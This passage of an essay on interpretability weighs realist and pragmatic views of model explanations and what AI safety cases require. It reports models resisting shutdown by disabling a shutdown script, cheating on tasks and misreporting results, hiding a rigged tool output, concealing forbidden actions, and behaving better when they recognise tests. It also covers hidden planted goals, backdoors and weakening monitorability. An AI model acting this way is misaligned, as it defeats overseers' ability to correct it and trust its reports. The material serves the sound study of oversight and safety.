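Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check the answers. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of four leading sparse autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features while explaining about 71 per cent of the variation. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. The recovered features were mostly the common ones. When all features were equally common, the fourth design recovered 99.9 per cent and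 the others almost none. So sparse autoencoders can find true features, but we can't tell from the usual reconstruction score when they have.

A statistical version of the contrast compares each feature with an artificial decoy that has similar correlations with the other features but no connection to the property of interest. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied this test to 512 features of a small Pythia model and found that 129 carried information about whether a film review was favourable, with at most 10 per cent of these findings expected to be false. Enkhbayar treats the other three quarters as noise or spurious correlation. This goes too far, because a feature can fail the test for lack of data, and passing it supports only the claim that the information is present.

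### Features as real patterns

In "Real Patterns" (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett took a position between realism and instrumentalism. He argued that a pattern is real if people can use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing every item, and to make predictions. His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. Some groups of five cells, called gliders, move diagonally across the grid. The rule does not mention gliders, but someone who knows about them can predict where one will be without calculating every cell. Dennett also held that two people can find different patterns in the same data, one simpler and one more accurate, without either being mistaken.

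If a feature is real whenever it helps compress a network's activations, the San Francisco feature and its eleven successors can all be real, even though they come from dictionaries of different sizes. Researchers can also measure the compression. At the layer of Gemma 2 that Korznikov and colleagues studied, each list of activations has 2,304 numbers. A dictionary with 160 active features describes the list with 160 names and 160 strengths, or 320 numbers, about a seventh as many. But their restricted dictionaries, whose directions are largely random, compress the activations just as much and explain 79 per cent of the variation, compared with 85 per cent for trained ones. If compression were enough to make a feature real, these largely random directions would be almost as real as learned ones.

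Prediction therefore has to be the main test of whether a feature is real. The code error feature predicted what Claude would do in situations that had played no part in choosing its label. The label "coffee" predicted wrongly for the word "coffin", although the pattern "coff" may be real. Under Dennett's standard, a feature must be more than useful to someone, but it need not belong to a single correct list. However, this standard can miss rare dangers, as an average error can, because a description that ignores ten sabotaged programs in a million is shorter and almost as accurate.

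### Meaning and neighbouring features

Grindrod's objection concerns the label. Holism about meaning, which is distinct from Duhem's holism about testing, is the view that a word's meaning depends partly on its relations to other words. Language models seem to fit this view because they place words with similar meanings close together. Two models can use quite different coordinates and still represent a word the same way, provided it has the same neighbours in both.

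Grindrod argues that being able to rebuild activations from features does not show that a word's meaning is a sum of simpler meanings. Someone could print each English word on its own sheet of paper, cut each sheet into ten strips, and rebuild many words from the same strips without learning anything about what the words mean. In one small model, four features account for most of the activity on "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. They respond to forms of "grow", to "-ing" endings, to certain first-person contexts and to verbs about the body. The feature for "grow" supplies nearly all the meaning, so the word has hardly been broken down. Grindrod proposes instead treating features as further points in the web of similarities, alongside words.

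Grindrod accepts that successful steering suggests features have a causal role, so this holism does not undermine the claims that information is present and that the network uses it. But it does suggest a label can mislead when read in isolation. Ronge and colleagues found five features about coffee in a single layer, with descriptions such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". They chose ten terms to fit each description, but the features' activity did not reliably follow the differences between the descriptions. Each label was roughly right about the general topic but did not show how its feature differed from the others.

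The coding company has the same problem with "this code is wrong". Clumsy programming is only one alternative, since directions for "this code is unusual", "this code is unfinished" and "a reviewer will complain about this" are probably nearby and would also tend to give high readings on faulty programs.

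## The case for judging explanations by their usefulness

The coding company might never find out which of these neighbouring labels is correct. Two leading interpretability teams would now advise it to worry less about the label and learn what the direction can do. Neel Nanda and colleagues made the best-known case for this approach in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Their team had set out to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, a goal called ambitious interpretability. After disappointing progress, they turned to pragmatic interpretability, which means choosing problems that matter for safety and measuring progress by whether their methods solve them.

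### Proxy tasks and simple methods

The team is mainly concerned with future systems. Nobody can experiment on these yet, so the team works on proxy tasks, which are measurable problems in today's models. Success on a good proxy task would make researchers more confident that they are getting closer to the real goal. For instance, if the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when they recognise a test, a proxy task is to find a current model that does this and suppress the behaviour.

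Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved 0 per cent of the time in the company's existing tests for misaligned behaviour. It had become much better at recognising tests, and when it recognised one it chose the most ethical action. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's activations on prompts that did and did not suggest a test, and subtracted the resulting direction while the model ran. The model then misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. The best direction came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it. Google DeepMind concludes that a very incomplete understanding of the model was enough.

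The example also poses a difficulty for instrumentalists, which Nanda and colleagues mention in a footnote. The direction might include something related to misbehaviour as well as something related to tests, in which case subtracting it could have caused the misbehaviour instead of uncovering it. They doubt that this happened, but Anthropic can learn about its model from the 8 per cent figure only if it did not. To use the figure, Anthropic therefore has to believe something about what the direction represents.

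The team also recommends trying the simplest method first, a policy it calls method minimalism. In one study, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked on maths problems on a computer that would shut down before the model had finished them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and guessed that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and let the computer shut down. When they changed the prompt to make clear that the shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that they stopped there, without examining any activations. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resist shutdown even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation that worked for Gemini does not cover every model.

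Nanda and colleagues adopted this policy partly because of their own work on sparse autoencoders. In 2024 they measured progress by how closely an autoencoder reconstructed a model's activations with few active features. They found designs that lowered the error, but they could not say how low it had to be or what the autoencoder would then be useful for. They learned more by testing a prediction about a practical task. They expected a probe that used only a few readable features to hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. The team cites one study in which they seemed better at detecting personal information, though they did worse on English-only data.

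Sparse autoencoders have helped researchers discover things they were not looking for, such as the fact that models represent whether they know facts about a given person or place. Nanda and colleagues now recommend them for this kind of discovery. Someone who already knows what to look for should collect examples of it and use a simpler method, as the coding company did to find its direction.

A year later Anthropic's team moved in the same direction. Its main aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic's models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company needs to find out why. The team has found it hard to explain a model's mechanisms completely but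 has made good progress in translating activations into text. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### The reply from ambitious interpretability

Nanda and colleagues advise researchers to explore an idea for a fixed period, about two weeks in their own team, and drop it if they cannot find a task that confirms it. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that the most important discoveries are not made this way. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before developing their theories. If they had pursued only ideas with a foreseeable use within ten years, they might not have found them. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress consists of small improvements.

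Some evidence from interpretability supports the critic. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* notes that the discovery of induction heads, the pair of attention heads that continue a pattern, led to better versions of a rival to the transformer. Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and they want some of it to continue. Their only objection is that too many researchers already prefer it because they enjoy it. Even Lindsey, whose team they admire, told them that he finds practical tasks useful for confirming a result but not particularly helpful while looking for one.

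*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an individual researcher's critique, makes a different complaint. Examining a model's internals takes extra effort, but pragmatists compare the results with those of methods that treat the model as a closed box. Research that wins this comparison survives, whether or not it helped anyone understand the model. On this view, a field cannot keep separate standards for understanding and performance, because the performance standard will replace the other.

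Nanda and colleagues allow proxy tasks that test understanding as well as performance. In one such task, researchers use a hypothesis about a model's mechanism to predict the result of an intervention. For example, if a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply. A realist would ask for the same experiment. Realists and those who judge explanations by their usefulness differ over explanations that pass no such test. A researcher who hopes to reverse engineer a model may value a dictionary with a lower reconstruction error as a step towards the truth, whereas Google DeepMind holds that reverse engineering, too, should be judged by what it achieves on tasks.

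### Tools that turn activations into text

Natural language autoencoders and activation oracles are an obvious choice for a pragmatist because anyone can read their output. Training them normally would require activations paired with correct descriptions, which nobody has. *LatentQA* describes training on questions with approximate answers instead. Researchers might tell a model to work quantum mechanics into its next reply, record its activations during the conversation, and write questions whose answers follow from that instruction. They train a second model to answer such questions from the activations alone.

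But a question also gives the second model a hint, so it can guess a plausible answer without using the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several of these question-answering tools and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted their scores by up to 10 per cent. One tool gave a made-up reason about memorable brand names when asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks.

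Natural language autoencoders need no questions, because reconstruction takes the place of a direct check, as Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains. If *h* is the original list of activations, *r* the list that the second copy of the model rebuilds from the text, and *m* the average of all the lists, the score is

share recovered = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *r*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *m*‖²)

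A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the text helped no more than guessing the average every time.

A false description can score higher than a true one, as an invented example with two activations shows. Suppose the average, *m*, is (0, 0) and a passage about Korean history produces the activations (0.6, 0.8). The second copy rebuilds (0.6, 0.4) from the true description "records of a Korean dynasty". The squared error is 0.4² = 0.16, and the squared distance from the average is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so the description recovers 84 per cent. The second copy rebuilds (0.6, 0.6) from the false description "names a king of a Korean dynasty", which recovers 96 per cent. The false description scores higher because the second copy has learned to associate mentions of kings with activations like these, and the score is calculated without comparing the description with the passage.

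Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that training made the tool more useful but not more truthful about details. As reconstruction improved, the explanations became more informative on five tasks with known answers, although some gains were small. On one task, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent. The rate of false claims about the passage stayed roughly the same.

The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims made it worse on average than deleting false ones, but false claims that fitted the topic also helped the reconstruction, and the results were too noisy to show whether any one claim was true. Repetition was a better guide, because claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring words were more likely to be true. All these checks concern claims about the input text, which anyone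 can verify by reading it, so they don't provide an error rate for claims about what the model suspects or plans.

The two copies might also develop a private code. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score kept rising. The finished tools do not seem to rely on such a code, because the score fell only slightly when the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points or translated them into French.

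Editing an explanation provides a causal test. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 read instructions showing that even numbers would earn a reward, and was then asked for a random odd number. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the explanations did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalised", rebuilt the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random direction. Since the edit did not mention giving an odd number, this is good evidence that the explanation captured something the model used. However, the tendency to give even numbers was fragile and did not seem to occur on the public version of the model.

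A method minimalist would prefer a tool with less capacity to invent things. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one that uses a single linear map at each layer to read off words for the concepts a model represents. It produces lists of words instead of sentences and still needs a filter for spurious words, but in their tests it was better than two earlier versions at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

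### Auditing games

Researchers can measure usefulness more directly if they plant a goal in a model and ask other people to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues invented an academic paper that listed 52 supposed preferences of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The list included a preference for recipes with chocolate and one against telling people to see a doctor. They trained a model on documents about the paper, then taught it to act on 47 of the preferences and conceal this. Other researchers, who did not know the goal, tried to uncover it.

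*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* praises this game as a test of understanding but notes that the investigators had a dataset containing the suspicious documents, so some successful methods amounted to elaborate searches for them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with AI agents in place of people and withheld the training data from some of them. The agents used different combinations of tools to investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. An agent won if its report established that the model knew its odd preferences were documented flaws in reward models.

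Agents with a natural language autoencoder could win without access to the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had not reliably seen this with earlier tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the explanations of the model's activations, and found the behaviour described as a known bias of reward models. The autoencoder also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help agents with or without the data. They revealed individual habits, such as a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected those habits.

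However, the autoencoder's usefulness depended on what else the agents could search. Agents that could search only the first stage of training data, which contained the invented paper, usually found the paper almost at once and gained nothing from the autoencoder. They did better than agents with all the data, which tended to search the later stages, where they expected the cause to be. The autoencoder also did not help agents find significantly more of the odd habits, and versions trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. The grading may also have favoured the autoencoder slightly, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had added a rule that gave credit for evidence from the model's internals, which they thought the original rules undervalued.

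A realist can object that the autoencoder may have drawn the winning sentence from its own weights instead of the activations. It began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had learned about the invented paper too. This hardly matters for the audit, which was meant to establish whether the model had learned about the paper. Anything the copy retains from before it became a translation tool, the model learned as well. The source would matter a great deal if someone used the same sentence as evidence of what the model was considering when it wrote the recipe.

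### What a model's own reasoning can predict

The researchers in the shutdown study solved their problem by reading what Gemini had written, but a model's written reasoning may not faithfully record how it reached its answer. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how informative such accounts are. They asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient with a given age, type of chest pain and blood pressure had heart disease, and had each model explain its answer. Another model then predicted how the first would answer a similar question that differed in at most two details. It made one prediction after seeing only the original question and answer, and another after seeing the explanation too. The study used 7,000 pairs of questions, with the similar questions taken from real datasets.

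The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, for example, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent. Across the 18 models the gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, equivalent to 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. The conclusion was the same when the predictors saw the models' step-by-step reasoning instead of the explanations written for users.

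Mayne and colleagues call their measure a test of faithfulness, but it tests whether an explanation helps people predict outputs, which an explanation could do without describing the model's steps. A model's own explanations helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. If any sensible justification of the answer were enough, the source should not matter. The advantage therefore suggests that a model's explanation contains information about how that particular model decides, which is closer to the realist's concern.

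Some explanations misled every predictor, in about 6 to 9 per cent of cases for the leading models and about 15 per cent for the worst small one. For example, GPT-5.2 was given a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on and explained that, with equal numbers, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men. Anyone relying on its stated principle would have wrongly predicted that it would go straight on.

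An instrumentalist can reasonably keep using explanations like these without accepting all of them, as a doctor does with a patient's account of an illness. The difficulty is what the explanations leave out. Opus 4.6 never mentioned the reward for even numbers. In another test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the model solve a sum with a calculating tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning that the tool had returned a different one, so someone who read only its reply would have concluded that the tool worked.

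Reading activations can fill some of these gaps, though it can also miss things the model says outright. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested. They found such signs with an autoencoder in more than 5 per cent of conversations on 10 of 16 tests. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote down any suspicion. But on a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, its words revealed suspicion more often than the autoencoder did, probably because the researchers had sampled only 50 positions from each long response.

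Written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that relied on written reasoning because it worked for the previous model would have to test whether it still works for each new one.

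### Whether success carries over

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to optimize it. Nanda and colleagues apply this to their own approach. A lie detector that responds only to a model's explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score very well on a proxy task but miss every carefully planned deception. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways the proxy could diverge from the real goal, and to change the proxy when it does.

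Joshi and colleagues argue that causal analysis can help predict when this will happen. Suppose researchers change some activations and a model refuses harmful requests more often. They can conclude that the change works under the conditions they tested, but not that it will work on new kinds of prompts designed to defeat refusals.

They compare the problem to telling apart two iron filings that look alike and weigh the same, only one of which is magnetised. Only a magnet reveals the difference, but someone who needs a filing for its weight can use either. Similarly, the difference between wrong and clumsy code doesn't matter for the coding company's editor notes, but it does for its safety monitor.

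A claim that an explanation is useful also needs a control, just as a claim about mechanism needs a comparison with a randomized network. Readers may do better with an explanation because it makes them think longer, or because any fluent account of the topic contains helpful hints. The random direction in the odd-number experiment and the explanations by other models in Mayne and colleagues' study both served as such controls. For the auditing game, researchers could give some agents explanations generated from unrelated activations and see how many still won.

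Realists object more generally that lasting usefulness would be a miracle if the explanation were not at least partly true. Nanda and colleagues come close to accepting this. In their view, networks contain some prominent, readable structure and a long tail of messy heuristics, and interpretability has succeeded by focusing on the readable part. A selective realist would explain in the same way why a very incomplete explanation works. This does not show that every part of a useful explanation is true, since the autoencoder's invented kings also help with reconstruction. Nor does it show that researchers should pursue truth directly, because they often find out which parts are true by trying to use them.

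Nobody needs a theory of why a tool works when results come back quickly, as they did when Anthropic's researchers looked for the faulty data behind the Russian replies. But a proxy task is useful only if success on it carries over to a situation nobody has tested, so relying on one requires an untested belief that it will. The coding company uses sabotage on instruction as its proxy, and it would still need that belief after testing more varieties of such sabotage.

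## What a safety case needs an explanation to show

A realist would answer that the company can justify that belief only by finding out what produces sabotage inside the assistant. The reasoning applies to safety cases in general:

1. A safety case makes claims about situations that nobody has observed yet.
2. If a system's behaviour may change in those situations, a match with its observed behaviour does not support the claims.
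3. Only a true description of the mechanism behind the behaviour supports them.
4. Therefore a safety case that relies on an explanation needs a true one.

The first premise holds for nearly every safety case, since companies write them to justify future use. Naming an application and an environment narrows the claim, but customers will still ask the coding assistant next week for programs that nobody has requested before. But a claim about the future doesn't always require knowledge of a mechanism. If next week's requests are like last week's and the assistant handles them the same way, a random sample of last week's programs is good evidence about next week's. Pollsters forecast elections like this without knowing how each voter decides. The realist therefore needs the second premise, and some reason to think that behaviour may change.

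### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose the company gives the assistant 3,000 programming tasks and its reviewers find no sabotage. If the assistant sabotages a proportion *p* of its programs, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

This comes to about 5 per cent when *p* is 0.1 per cent, and less when *p* is higher. Statisticians therefore call 0.1 per cent the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate. For *n* tests without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

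The true rate may well be zero. But if the assistant then writes a million programs, the clean record is compatible with about 1,000 sabotaged ones. To lower the limit to ten in a million, the company would need about 300,000 clean tests and reviewers who could recognise sabotage in any of them.

The calculation also assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the assistant's work and that *p* is the same in tests as in ordinary use. If the second assumption is false, more tests will not fix the problem. If the assistant behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognised all 3,000, then the company has learned nothing about how often the assistant sabotages customers' programs.

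### Models that recognise tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. If the coding assistant were equally suspicious, the 3,000 tests would include only 120 that it did not suspect were tests. The upper limit from 120 clean tests is about 2.5 per cent, or 25,000 programs in a million.

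This count is pessimistic, because a model may suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it would have anyway. Even when suspicion does change the model's behaviour, it undermines the test only if it is more common in tests than in ordinary use, because a model that is equally suspicious in both would behave just as well in use.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety evaluations and in comparable situations from real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but its idea of the evaluation's purpose did matter. Stating the correct purpose and stating an incorrect one moved its score substantially in opposite directions.

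*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the more worrying pattern. peralice gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Version 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when told at the start of the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Telling version 5.1 the same thing lowered its rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the figures come from a single task. But Anthropic released the two versions about two months apart, so a developer should not assume that a new model will react to tests as the last one did.

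The second premise therefore describes a real problem. In Hsu and Arnesen's study the tests overstated the risk, which is the safer mistake, but a developer cannot know in advance which way its tests will err on a new model. OpenAI has begun to track the size of the gap. For behaviour that is common and visible in ordinary use, an instrumentalist could reasonably argue that measuring the gap makes explaining it unnecessary. But the coding company cannot measure the gap for sabotage, because it would first have to detect the sabotage in its customers' programs.

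### Guarantees that hold even if the explanation is false

The third premise is wrong as it stands, and compact proofs are the clearest counterexample. A compact proof is a mathematical guarantee about a network's performance that takes far less calculation than running the network on every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick out the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists, so they could also try every list and compare the results.

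They then worked out how the networks do the task. Each network gives more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and copies the number that gets the most. From this explanation they wrote programs that calculate a lower limit on a network's accuracy from its weights. They also proved that, for any network of this design, the result never exceeds its true accuracy. The explanation only suggests where to simplify. Wherever a program skips part of the network's calculation, it has to assume that part has the worst possible effect on accuracy.

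A small invented example shows why a false explanation is harmless here. Suppose a network's answer is right whenever

main part + rest > 0

and an explanation claims that the rest hardly matters. The main part is 5 on 90 of 100 inputs and 2 on the other ten. A program can skip the rest if it first calculates how negative the rest could ever be. If the answer is −1, the main part wins on every input and the guarantee is 100 per cent. If it is −3, only the 90 inputs are certain and the guarantee falls to 90 per cent. If it is −6, the explanation was badly wrong and the guarantee is 0 per cent, which is useless but still true.

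The averages for the 151 networks follow the same pattern:

| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat the network as three separate paths and assume the worst about the order of the numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also use what each path does | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating out the parts that barely vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

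Trying every list gives the best guarantee and requires no explanation. The last two rows show that, among proofs that take less computation, those that use the explanation better give better guarantees. Gross and colleagues also compared networks using proofs that all treat a network's attention as depending on a single direction that represents size. They could guarantee higher accuracy for networks that fitted this description more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism, and cites two later studies that use the method.

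Instrumentalists can point out that the explanation served only as a tool for finding the proof. Realists can reply that the tool worked better the closer it was to the truth, and that nobody can test a language model on every input. *Evaluating Explanations* holds that a nontrivial guarantee generally requires an explanation of causes and mechanisms. This leaves the realist with a weaker third premise, that for large networks a useful guarantee will probably require a largely true explanation.

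No one can yet offer such a guarantee for a coding assistant. The transformers in the study had only one layer, and even in those, small errors added up. If ten skipped parts can each shift a score by 1 in either direction, random shifts would typically total about 3, but a proof has to allow for 10. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical case instead. For a safety case, this would lose the main benefit of a proof, because someone who plants a backdoor arranges for the shifts not to be random.

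The guarantees are also averages. A network with an accuracy of 99.92 per cent is still wrong on more than 13,000 lists, and these could be the ones that matter. A proof also needs a mathematical statement of the property to be proved. "Picks the largest number" is easy to state mathematically, but nobody has a mathematical definition of "knowingly inserts faulty code", or of the requests that customers will send.

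Developers have other grounds for claims about new situations, though none as strong as a proof. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, assumes that AI capabilities will not leap far ahead without a comparable increase in computing power and research effort. If so, developers could discover mistaken assumptions on slightly weaker models before the mistakes become dangerous. It also describes "inability" cases, in which developers argue that a system lacks the skills to cause the harm. For example, a model that can barely program cannot hide a subtle fault in code. But this argument is ceasing to work for the most capable models. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) says that Anthropic's models, if nobody monitors them, are capable of "a lot of quite scary things".

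The third premise also wrongly suggests that a true description is enough. A true account of how the backdoored model handles prompts dated 2023 would not cover prompts dated 2024. A safety case that argues from mechanism needs a description that is true and omits nothing that could become dangerous. How demanding this requirement is depends on the claim being defended.

### Matching the standard to the claim

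Suppose the coding company discovers that its assistant sometimes sabotages programs, and responds with a monitor and then with retraining. It might make any of these claims along the way:

| Safety claim | What the surrogate has to get right |
|---|---|
| The assistant has a problem | Where to look |
| The monitor catches 99 per cent of sabotage | Its readings on the kinds of sabotage that will occur |
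| Retraining removed the cause | The mechanism that produced the sabotage, and any substitute for it |
| The assistant contains no mechanism for sabotage | Everything in the network that could produce it |

A single confirmed case is enough to show that a problem exists. The surrogate that led researchers to the case can be false, as long as they confirm the case by other means. Anthropic's researchers did this when they traced the Russian replies to faulty training data. Researchers may not need a surrogate at all. When an automatic grader flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating, peralice at first blamed the grader, then compared the model's account of its solution with the code and found that the model had misreported the numbers in it.

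A problem inside the network is harder to confirm. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes signs of concealment and rule-breaking in the model's activations while it did something forbidden, even when its written reasoning showed none. Anyone can check from the record that the model broke a rule, but the claim that it represented its action as concealment depends on the label "concealment" being true.

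Researchers can measure the share of sabotage a monitor catches even if they have mislabelled what it detects. If they plant 300 faults and the monitor catches them all, the upper limit on the share it misses is about 1 per cent, by the same rule as before. But this limit applies only to sabotage like the planted faults. If a tenth of real sabotage is of a type the monitor always misses, it will catch at most 90 per cent. A true account of what the monitor detects would help the company judge whether such a type exists.

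The figure also applies to only one model. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let monitors catch AI agents, mostly by reading the agents' actions and written reasoning. They report that many of these properties are weakening in newer models, some faster than they expected.

To claim that a fix removed the cause, the company has to know what the cause was. Good behaviour after the fix is not enough, as Fable 5.2 shows. On a benchmark of tasks that tempt models to cheat, it cheated in about 10 per cent of runs, against about 30 per cent for the next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5. But it also exploited accidental flaws in the scoring of an ordinary programming task. peralice, who thought for a while that Anthropic might have solved the problem, now tentatively judges that Fable 5.2 exploits weak grading about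 as much as Opus 5.5. Training may have taught Fable 5.2 to avoid obvious traps without removing its tendency to cheat.

The company would do better to identify the mechanism before retraining, confirm by intervention that it produces the sabotage, and check after retraining that neither this mechanism nor another can still produce it. This requires explanatory faithfulness, but only for one behaviour. In the invented network with two copies of its input, someone who removed the first copy would be wrong to conclude that the cause was gone, because the second copy produces the same output.

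The claim that a network contains no dangerous mechanism is the hardest for an explanation to support. The explanation has to be complete as well as true, because any number of true findings can leave a dangerous part unexamined. A high average faithfulness score doesn't establish completeness, since the missing part may hardly affect the average. For example, a dictionary of features could easily leave a rarely used mechanism unexplained.

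### Looking for a feature that is almost never active

In 2024 Roger Grosse sketched for Anthropic how a safety case might argue that a model has no dangerous intentions. The sketch is for models so capable that their developers can no longer argue that the models are incapable of causing harm. It was a hypothetical example, not company policy. According to the post it appeared in, none of the sketches there fully dealt with the risk of sabotage.

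In the sketch, researchers use sparse autoencoders or a similar method to find features "of high concern", such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan. The company monitors these features while people use the model. If they become active more than a few times, it withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one. Features of medium concern, such as deception, matter only in some settings, because a model may have good reason to bluff in a game. Researchers would validate the method by testing it on models that other people had deliberately trained to be dangerous.

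This safety case relies on the feature staying inactive, so errors in either direction undermine it. If the feature misses some harmful plans, its inactivity is weak evidence that the model has none, and Tian and colleagues found that even well-labelled features can miss much of the text they should respond to. If it responds to harmless text once in a million replies, it will activate 1,000 times over a billion replies, and the company will withdraw a safe model. A roughly correct label may be enough for steering, but this case needs a feature that is active when the model has a harmful intent and at practically no other time.

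Readers of the sketch soon asked how anyone would find such a feature. A sparse autoencoder learns only features that are active somewhere in its training data, and by definition a feature of high concern is almost never active in a well-behaved model. Researchers could instead train the autoencoder on activations from the model before safety training, or on activations recorded while the model reads other systems' misbehaviour. They could also instruct the model to misbehave, or push its activations until it does.

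Each of these methods produces a feature for something close to the real danger, but not for the danger itself. A model can read about a harmful plan without having one, and carrying out a plan on request differs from forming it unprompted. The coding company's example has the same weakness, because the company asked its assistant for the sabotage. Features of medium concern are easier to find because models often lie harmlessly, for instance when they play a dishonest car salesman. Researchers could find a deception feature in such conversations and test whether it also responds when a model vouches for code with a backdoor in it.

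The sketch itself lists the search for high-concern features as an open problem. Its defenders replied that a combination of features might work where no single feature does. For example, the company could raise the alarm when a feature for harmful intent is active and the features that attribute thoughts to a fictional character are not. This would reduce false alarms from novels and role-play. It would not help with a harmful intention that has no feature in the dictionary, and a developer watching the dictionary's features can't tell whether the model has such an intention or no harmful intentions at all.

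### Google DeepMind's understanding-based case

Google DeepMind's 2025 plan also proposes an "understanding-based" safety case, in which developers argue that a system is safe because they understand how it makes decisions. This comes closer than any other published proposal to what the realist wants. In the plan's safety cases for misuse, by contrast, a red team attacks the system on the developer's behalf and tries to get past its safeguards. Shah and colleagues propose giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because real attackers may try much harder. The red team needs enough skill and effort to stand in for those attackers, but it doesn't need a theory of the model.

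Nobody can stand in for a model's own hidden motives in this way, so an understanding-based case has to rely on the explanation. A mistaken explanation wastes a red team's time if developers use it to suggest where to look, but the mistake may go unnoticed until it causes harm if the explanation is the main reason for releasing the model. In that case, developers would need to be confident that their description of the parts of the network they examined is correct, that it still holds on unfamiliar inputs, and that the parts they did not examine cannot take over its behavior.

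The plan's definition of misalignment makes the task harder still. Shah and colleagues define it as a system "knowingly" causing harm against its developer's intent, but they count as knowing both an "instinctive" bias picked up in training and cases where training has convinced the model that a harmful action is good. The coding company's monitor checks for a state that registers code as wrong. An assistant that had learned to regard an insecure practice as correct would never enter that state when using it, although by this definition it might still be inserting the fault knowingly.

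Current methods fall well short of the required confidence. In discussing how interpretability might support safety cases, AISI warned against expecting high confidence from the sketches researchers could write in 2024. Two years later, Barez and colleagues still find it unclear whether methods that study mechanisms are sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly. Those failures are what make an understanding-based case attractive.

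### Interpretability in published risk reports

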